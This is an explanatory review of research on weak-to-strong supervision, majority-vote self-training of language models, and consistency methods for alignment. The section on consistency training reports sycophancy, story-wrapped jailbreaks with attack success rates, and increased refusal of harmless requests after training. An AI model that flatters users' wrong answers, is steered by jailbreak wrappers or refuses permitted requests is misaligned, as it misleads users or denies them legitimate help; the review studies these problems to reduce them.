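Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, studied this problem with a stand-in. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model take the place of the human supervisor and label training examples for a much larger one:

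1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of the examples, using their true labels.
2. Have this weak supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

Noisy Student also trained students larger than their teachers, but those students started from random weights and learned from both true labels and the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues gave a pretrained student only the weak labels. They hoped that pretraining had already taught it the relevant concepts, so the labels would only have to indicate which task to perform.

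The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy with true labels. In one test, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled ImageNet photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple classifier that used features from DINO, a network pretrained on images without labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones, so it recovered 7.6/18.3, or about 42% of the gap. A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so it recovered 58%. A higher share therefore doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

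### Language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models related to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. One of the three tasks was reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots.

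| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | Most effective addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to about 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further pretraining on the chatbot conversations |

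Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but results were worst in reward modeling, the task closest to how companies trained chatbots. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels. Training in several steps, with each model labeling puzzles for a somewhat larger one, improved the chess results. This method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

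A student that outperforms its supervisor hasn't necessarily learned anything from the weak labels. In chess, some large student models with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning than before it.

### Adding the student's own answers

The confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of two labels:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own hardened answer

The weak label is the supervisor's probability for "yes". The hardened answer is 1 if the student's probability for "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold changes with each batch so that half the hardened answers are "yes", which suits these tasks because their classes are about equally common. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

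Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, which equals 0.825. Training therefore makes the student slightly more confident in "yes", although the supervisor favored "no". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but doesn't change its answer.

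The second part of the target is a pseudo-label, and its weight rises during training, as in Lee's method. Burns and colleagues also note that this is closely related to entropy minimization. Lee's network had some true labels to counteract its wrong pseudo-labels, but this student has only the supervisor's labels. The method can therefore reinforce the student's mistakes, and it makes most sense when the student's own answers are better than the supervisor's.

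The results fit this explanation. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also did not help on some tasks where larger models did worse even with true labels. Because the threshold depends on the expected mix of answers, the method is practical only when there are few possible answers.

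Burns and colleagues also tried other semi-supervised methods in early tests, without fully tuning them. Penalizing the student for changing its answer when a question was rephrased did not help, nor did averaging its weights over time. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

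With plain fine-tuning, students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions. The confidence loss reduced this copying. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels.

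How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake, as the earlier theory of pseudo-label correction would suggest. In one test, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

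Copying also increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of this benefit.

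Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, reproduced this rise and fall with artificial data. Each example contained an easy pattern, a hard one or both. The supervisor, a linear network, could learn only the easy patterns and had to guess on the 30% of examples with only hard ones. It should therefore have been wrong on about 15% of examples, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. The student was a two-layer network that could learn both kinds of pattern, and the outcome depended on how many weak labels it received:

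- With 75, it fitted every label but was about as accurate as the supervisor.
- With 2,000, it also fitted the labels but became more accurate than the supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate early on and then got worse with further training.

The student learned the hard pattern from examples that contained both the easy and the hard pattern, as in Shin and colleagues' account. Oh and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions. In their experiments they also observed the later decline, but they did not prove it.

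They attribute this to wrong labels coming to dominate the updates. Once the student gives a correct label a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is only 0.01. For a wrong label with a probability of 0.01, the slope is 0.99, so one wrong label has as much influence as 99 correct ones. Fitting the remaining wrong labels can then undo what the student has learned about the hard patterns.

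A test with altered MNIST digits gave weaker evidence. The student was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor with 1,000 weak labels and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500, but accuracy varied by one to three points between runs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels and proves bounds showing that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit the student's.

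### Does the student have to be more capable?

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher without being a stronger model or stopping training early. The teacher and student are both linear regressions with the same features and training rule. The teacher trains on noisy labels, and the student trains only on the teacher's predictions for new inputs.

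If there are at least as many new inputs as features, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. With fewer inputs, many sets of weights fit the teacher's predictions, and the training rule yields the smallest. The student then keeps only part of what the teacher learned, mainly the part about the directions in which inputs vary most. This improves accuracy if the discarded part contains more noise than useful information.

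In one simulation with 400 features, a student trained on fewer than about 17 pseudo-labels was less accurate than its teacher. With more pseudo-labels, the student was more accurate, until the two models became identical at 400. Adding pseudo-labels can therefore remove the student's advantage.

Extra capacity did matter in a second model, where teacher and student used different random features. The student needed more features than its teacher to outperform it, but having more wasn't always enough. All these results are for linear models, so they show that having few labels can cause the gain, but not that it did in OpenAI's experiments.

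### When the unlabeled data have a different mix

A teacher that has learned to recognize cows partly by their grassy backgrounds tends to be wrong on the minority of photographs that show cows on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* examines what happens when the minority's share differs between the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data. In its regression model, the student's gain over the teacher tends to shrink with the square of the difference. If the shares are 40% and 10%, the student can do worse than its teacher however many pseudo-labels it has.

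Tests on four image collections gave similar results. Students outperformed a teacher trained on few or no minority photographs when their unlabeled data had the same mix as the teacher's training data. The gain fell as the researchers balanced the unlabeled data, which added photographs that the teacher was likely to mislabel. The drop is surprising because balanced data usually reduce reliance on a misleading feature.

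As a remedy, the researchers retrained the student on the images it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to labels to which the student assigns low probability. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of networks and data.

### Choosing which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network on the weak teacher's internal activations to predict whether each answer is correct, instead of relying on the teacher's stated confidence. The network learns from a labeled dataset and then scores the teacher's answers to unlabeled questions. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

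The table shows percentage accuracy for a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.6 billion, both from the Qwen3 family of language models:

| Model and training | Multiple-choice questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 6.9 |
| Student, no fine-tuning | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| Student, random weak labels | 86.0 | 38.1 |
| Student, trusted weak labels | 87.1 | 44.1 |
| Student, true labels | 87.0 | 39.9 |

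Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the teacher's accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, random weak labels recover 87% of the gap by Uzunoğlu's measure, and trusted ones recover 101%. By Burns's measure, the student would already have recovered 78% of the gap before training on any weak labels.

In chess, students learned better from the trusted labels than from the same number of true labels, mainly because of which puzzles the trusted labels covered. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, almost as high as with the teacher's moves. Using each student as the next teacher raised the final accuracy to 48.2%. In another model family, OLMo2, the largest student did worse with trusted labels, solving 41.5% of puzzles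 compared with 54.5% with true ones.

The method reduces the need for true labels but doesn't remove it. The multiple-choice network learned from a different set of questions in the same format, and the chess network from other puzzles in the same collection. The scores became less reliable when the format changed.

### Choosing among supervisors

The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyze students that can reproduce some of a supervisor's errors but not others. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

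A student could have a lower or higher error than its supervisor, depending on which of the supervisor's errors it can represent. For example, if the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, its total error is 5. A student with an unavoidable error of 2 that can't represent the larger part inherits only the smaller one, for a total of 3. If the student can represent only the larger part, its total is 6.

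Unlabeled data can't always show which supervisor is better, even in unlimited amounts. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor labels and resulting students, but different true labels, so that a different supervisor is better in each. A few true labels can settle the question. The number needed depends mainly on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

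In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. The theory covers linear students with squared loss, and all the experiments use artificial data.

### How human supervisors differ

A student model may find a small model's mistakes easier to avoid than a person's mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one could probably predict what a reviewer would say, including the reviewer's systematic mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by including the weak supervisor's answer in every question, which made copying trivial. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

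The student's pretraining data may also have included examples of people performing the task. Simple science questions like those in the language tests probably appeared in its training text, whereas knowledge that no person has would not. The experiment with DINO partly addresses this concern, because DINO was pretrained without class labels and its students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. However, that pretraining had produced features that suited the task well.

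People might avoid giving wrong labels by labeling only easy cases. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess by fine-tuning models on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

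## What happens when language models are trained on majority votes?

Weak-to-strong training requires a supervisor that can label the questions, even if many of its labels are wrong. Without one, a language model can answer each question many times and use its most common answer as the pseudo-label. This is a form of self-training, but the model learns from the labels through reinforcement learning. The model takes actions and receives a reward for each, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, the action is a written solution, and the usual reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

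Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the correct answer with the model's own majority vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the test questions themselves but never uses the true answers:

1. Sample 64 solutions to a question.
2. Make the most common final answer the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions, and reward each with 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
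4. Update the model so that the rewarded solutions become more probable.

### A vote between two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability p. To keep the arithmetic short, let it sample three solutions instead of 64. A correct solution loses the vote only if the other two are both wrong, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong solution earns it with probability 1 − p². Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that the average push on the log-odds of the correct answer is then

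push = p(1 − p) × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.6, correct solutions earn the reward 84% of the time and wrong ones 64% of the time. The push is +0.048, and a step of size 1 raises p to 0.611. If p is 0.4, the two percentages swap, the push is −0.048, and p falls to 0.389. With enough updates, p approaches 1 if it starts at 0.6 and 0 if it starts at 0.4. Entropy minimization pushes p in the same directions, about twice as strongly at these values.

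Sampling more solutions makes the second case worse. When p is 0.4, a vote among three solutions picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a vote among 64 does so about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote can be wrong. The sample may be unlucky, which extra solutions can fix, or the model's most probable answer may be wrong, which they can't. The votes aren't enough to identify which questions have the second problem, since the leading answer gets about 60% of the votes in both examples.

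### Large gains in mathematics

Training on majority votes can still raise accuracy considerably. If a model answers every question correctly 60% of the time, training on its votes could raise its accuracy from 60% to 100%. The correct answer can also win with far less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among many answers.

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. Qwen is Alibaba's model family and Llama is Meta's. The first three tests contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

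| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains were much smaller in science, where the questions are multiple-choice and wrong votes are spread over only a few answers. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another company, gained 10 points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

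After training, a model could be more accurate than its original majority vote, because the pseudo-labels change during training and what the model learns from one question can change its vote on another. In one run by Wang and colleagues, a Llama model learned to solve about 90% of the questions its original vote had got right, along with some that the vote had got wrong.

### Sharpening and collapse

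He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, examined what happens when such training continues for longer. They argue that any reward drawn from the model itself sharpens its initial preferences, meaning that it makes already favored answers more probable. Their proof for majority votes includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the previous version of the model. If training ran to its optimum before the next vote, then

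new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two, whether or not it was correct. Real updates achieve only part of this increase. The proof also assumes that the majority answer never changes.

In their main experiment, He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on true answers. Later, the model's agreement with its own votes kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers tuned the settings of five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable version of majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution produced very short solutions, since every extra word lowers the probability, and rewarding low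 entropy produced repetitive text.

Over 600 updates, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In another test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. After 100 updates, every vote on them was wrong, yet accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. "Stable" therefore means that training did not damage the model's general ability, even if the pseudo-labels were wrong.

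This helps explain an apparent exception. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition. Agreement among its solutions approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. The dataset was small, but the model was tested on the same problems it was trained on, and nearly all the votes on them were wrong. The model also had little accuracy to lose, since it started at 0.8%.

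Test-time reinforcement learning did more damage on a larger set of 1,351 mathematics questions, where it lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. But it raised the accuracy of a specialized mathematics Qwen model of the same size from 55.2% to 65.9%. The outcome therefore depends on what the model can already do as well as on the number of questions.

He and colleagues suggest predicting which models would benefit most from ordinary reinforcement learning by measuring how long each takes to collapse. Among seven models, those that took longer also gained more from training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They detect collapse by comparing the rewards with true answers, although they describe the test as label-free.

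### Why more problems can cause collapse

Sharpening each question separately can't explain why the number of questions matters. Ding attributes the effect to parameters that affect many questions at once. Suppose half the questions lead a model to favor "yes" and half to favor "no", and one shared parameter makes "yes" more probable everywhere. In Ding's model,

log-odds of "yes" = the question's own parameter + λ × the shared parameter

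One pass through N questions updates each question's own parameter once and the shared parameter N times. At first, the shared parameter's updates toward "yes" and "no" cancel out. But if chance produces slightly more "yes" votes, the shared parameter shifts toward "yes" on every question, which produces still more "yes" votes.

Meanwhile, the model's favored answer to each question becomes more probable. Once that probability exceeds about 0.79, training on that question dampens the shared shift instead of amplifying it. With more questions, each takes more updates to reach this point, so the shared shift has longer to grow.

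In simulations with λ = 0.1, the number of questions needed for collapse rose from 189 to 8,740 as the initial probability of the favored answers rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Doubling λ cut that number to less than a quarter. In the runs that collapsed, the model gave the same answer to every question. Its average reward approached 1 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version designed to have no shared shift never collapsed, but almost every run collapsed when Ding added a strong shift back. This supports the proposed cause, but the theory's best predictions of individual outcomes were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though almost none of its questions had started in the vulnerable range.

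Rewarding the network for using both answers equally, much as FreeMatch encourages a classifier to use all its classes, kept it from always giving the same answer. Its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is only a possible explanation for the threshold He and colleagues found.

### Weighted votes

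*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards most of the information in the samples. A vote of 60 to 4 gives the same pseudo-label as a vote of 33 to 31. RESTRAIN, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes it, gives pseudo-labels soft weights and penalizes low-confidence solutions. The soft weights resemble SoftMatch's weighting of doubtful images. The method proposed in *What If Consensus Lies?* accepts a majority answer only if the agreement is strong, which is closer to FixMatch's confidence threshold. It also uses negative labels, which mark answers as probably wrong.

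Weighting reduces the influence of close votes but doesn't identify the correct answer. If each solution's reward is the share of votes for its answer, the average push in the two-answer example is p(1 − p) × [p − (1 − p)], the same formula as before, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 still becomes less likely.

Wang and colleagues also make smaller updates when a vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 tests. On the 1,351 mathematics questions, it raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.3%, whereas ordinary test-time reinforcement learning lowered it to 10.9%. The method also stores earlier solutions and changes how the model learns from the votes, so weighting the updates explains only part of the result. In two tests with another model, replacing the variable weight with a constant lowered accuracy by 1.0 and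 3.8 points. On AIME 2025, training still collapsed for two of the five models.

### Rephrased questions and slower teachers

Co-rewarding has two versions. One compares the model's votes on a question with its votes on a paraphrase, which is consistency regularization applied to whole answers. The other takes pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the model, as Mean Teacher does.

Paraphrasing a question can expose an answer that depends on phrasing, but a model that has learned incorrect mathematics may give the same wrong answer to both wordings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the paraphrasing version raised the mathematics-trained Qwen model's accuracy on the 1,351 questions to 71.0%, compared with 65.9% for ordinary voting. The weaker Qwen model's accuracy fell to 10.8%, almost the same as with ordinary voting.

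The slow copy adds no outside information, since all its weights come from the model it supervises. Paraphrases add some if another model or a person writes them, because the writer must know which changes preserve the answer.

### Models that label for one another

In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two language models answer the same questions, and each earns rewards for matching the other's majority vote. This is close to co-training, but the models exchange labels for every question instead of only those with confident labels. A variant, Co-RL+, pairs models from different families and gives one of them questions rephrased by a third model, DeepSeek-R1.

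The table shows average accuracy (%) on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science for models trained on competition mathematics. "Slow copy" is the second version of Co-rewarding.

| Model | Before | Own votes | Slow copy | Co-RL+ | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
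| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ had a higher average score than training on true answers, but its labels weren't necessarily better. For Qwen2.5-7B, true answers gave better results on all three mathematics tests, and most of Co-RL+'s advantage came from a science test with 198 questions. The advantage over self-labeling is more convincing. By the end of training, the two larger models were about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with their own votes. Co-RL trains two models, so Yang and colleagues also compared it with training both models separately on their own votes and combining their answers, and Co-RL still did better.

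Their theory shows when exchanging labels helps. Consider a question with two possible answers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the models' probabilities of giving the correct one. A model that trains on its own votes moves toward the correct answer only if its probability is above 0.5. If the models learn from each other at the same rate, both move to the correct answer in the long run when

p₁ + p₂ > 1

If the two models give the correct answer with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the first therefore corrects the second. But with 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, although the first model would have found the correct answer by itself. Exchanging labels helps overall only if the answers a model favors by a wide margin are more often right than wrong.

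### Are copies of one model different views?

Two copies of a pretrained model start with the same knowledge and the same probabilities, so they are not different views in the sense of co-training. Their answers differ at first only because of random sampling. Yang and colleagues measured this on 500 mathematics problems, with one solution per model, before any reinforcement learning:

| Partner for Qwen2.5-3B | Exactly one is correct | Both give the same wrong answer |
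|---|---|---|
| Itself, sampled again | 22.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2% | 2.4% |

A copy of the model appears able to correct it on some problems because their solutions vary randomly, but a majority vote over many solutions would remove most of this variation. A different model from the same family was only slightly more useful by this measure.

Copies of the same model can come to give different answers when they train separately. At the end of training, the votes of two copies agreed on an average of 79.8% of problems, compared with 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% for Co-RL+. Even two copies did better on average than one model trained on its own votes. As with Co-teaching's two networks, separate training can stop a model from immediately reinforcing its own random mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that both copies learned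 in pretraining.

Models from different families are closer to separate views, but their errors are far from independent. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were both wrong on 37% of the problems. Their average accuracy was about 47%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 28%. Part of the difference is probably because some problems are hard for any model.

### Tool checks and true answers

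A tool can supply information that none of the models has. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before they determine the reward, so a wrong answer may not be chosen even if it is the most common. For example, a program could check a proposed solution by substituting it back into the equation. The check can override a confident pseudo-label, as the labeled images can in Meta Pseudo Labels. This works only for the parts of a problem that a tool can check.

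He and colleagues tested a related idea with puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. A small Qwen model that judged its own solutions improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Since there was no outside judge, the benefit came from checking being easier than solving. A version not trained to follow instructions succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check.

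People can also provide true answers to a few questions. If the reward depends on the true answer, the average push in the two-answer example is p(1 − p), or +0.24 when p is 0.4. That is five times as strong as the push of −0.048 from the model's own votes. If a group of similar questions shares this mistake, and an update on one moves them all equally, true answers to just over one in six of them are enough to turn the whole group toward the correct answer. True answers help most before the model has reinforced its mistake, because the share needed rises to just over four in nine if training has already lowered p to 0.1.

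Deciding which questions to get true answers for is harder. Choosing those with close votes would miss questions the model consistently gets wrong. Disagreement between models from different families is a better guide, as in Co-Testing, but finding mistakes the models share also requires true answers to some questions on which they agree.

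## Can consistency across prompts and answers replace labels in alignment?

Majority voting compares a model's answers to one question. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, also compare a model's answers across different prompts. Some do this to stop a model from changing its answer in response to irrelevant details, such as the user's opinion. This approach only requires the model to answer well when those details are absent. Others use consistency to identify true answers when nobody can label them, which is much harder.

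### Ignoring irrelevant cues

Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, and adds "I like answer A." A model that would otherwise choose B may now choose A. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy." Similarly, a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a story.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both problems as failures of consistency. They pair each clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, which adds misleading text to the same request. In output-based consistency training, a method from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, the model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

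FixMatch does much the same with weakly and strongly altered images, but it also trains on true labels and keeps updating its pseudo-labels. Here, the original model generates all the target answers before training begins.

The activation-based version, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The loss is

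loss = average of ‖a(wrapped) − a₀(clean)‖²

where a stands for the activations of the model in training and a₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer and the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. A preliminary test suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the clean activations into a small model as it processed wrapped prompts, it resisted the user's suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

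The table shows results for two Google models. "Resisted" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested. "Accuracy" is the percentage it answered correctly without any suggestion.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resisted | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
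| Output-based | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Activation-based | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| An older model's answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |

Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, lowered Gemini's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Training a model on its own answers avoids this problem because those answers are as good as the model.

In one test with harmful requests, output-based training cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation-based training cut it only to 52.2%. But output-based training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In a test of requests that look harmful but aren't, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after output-based training and to 95.2% after activation-based training.

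Both methods copy wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of clean questions correctly but only 65% of wrapped ones. Perfect consistency would raise its accuracy on wrapped questions to 80%, but a fifth of the training targets would be wrong, and the model would learn to repeat those answers even if a user pointed out the mistakes. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model had refused the clean version, because training could otherwise make the model consistently unsafe. People must also decide which text is irrelevant, just as they decide which changes to an image preserve its label.

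### Scoring the model's own answers

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on fixed answers makes a model memorize their wording. In their method, the student writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the clean prompt and calculates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the student's answer would be. The penalty for each token is

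penalty = log p(token | wrapped prompt, student) − log p(token | clean prompt, teacher)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before it. Suppose the user suggests answer C, and the student gives C a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.1. If the student writes C, the penalty is log 6, or 1.79, and training makes C less likely. If the student writes D, to which it gives 0.2 and the teacher 0.7, the penalty is −1.25 and D becomes more likely. Averaged over the student's answers, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, the same measure that virtual adversarial training uses.

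The student trains on the kinds of answer it produces itself, including ones that start by defending the user's choice. With fixed targets, it trains only on answers that the original model wrote without the cue.

Across three models, on-policy training lowered the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed targets lowered it to 11.2%. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of harmful prompts. On-policy training was the more robust defense overall when the researchers trained another model to find prompts that would defeat each one.

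On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. After sycophancy training with fixed targets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three general tests, but with on-policy training it lost about 7 points at most. Irpan and colleagues found no such losses from output-based training, so the loss probably depends on the model and the training setup.

Han and colleagues also used the method to teach a model to bring up safety facts without a reminder. The teacher's prompt might state that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student's prompt only asks for a toddler's snack recipe. On hazards from other subject areas, on-policy training did better than training on fixed targets for two of three models and about as well for the third. The method adds no new knowledge, so it works only if some prompt already makes the teacher behave well.

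### Searching activations for the truth

Sometimes no prompt reliably produces true answers. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain information about the correct answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract that information without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

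1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the language model's activations at the end of each statement.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the last word is no longer an obvious difference.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to give each statement a probability of being true.

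If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, the loss for each question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

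This loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", much as disagreement between two classifiers doesn't determine which class is which. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy under both interpretations and reported the higher figure.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each answer equally common, and a probe trained on true labels averaged 83.7%. In one model, adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still 83.8% accurate.

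### Any feature can be consistent

The premise of CCS is that few features other than truth satisfy its consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does. Take any such feature, for instance whether a question has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with

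p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The first term of the loss is [h − h]², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers depend only on word counts. Every possible labeling satisfies the consistency condition, as in co-training when the two views are copies of each other.

A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their values on any chosen questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves a slightly corrected version of the loss unchanged.

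The theorems don't show that a simple probe could represent such a feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, CCS's accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

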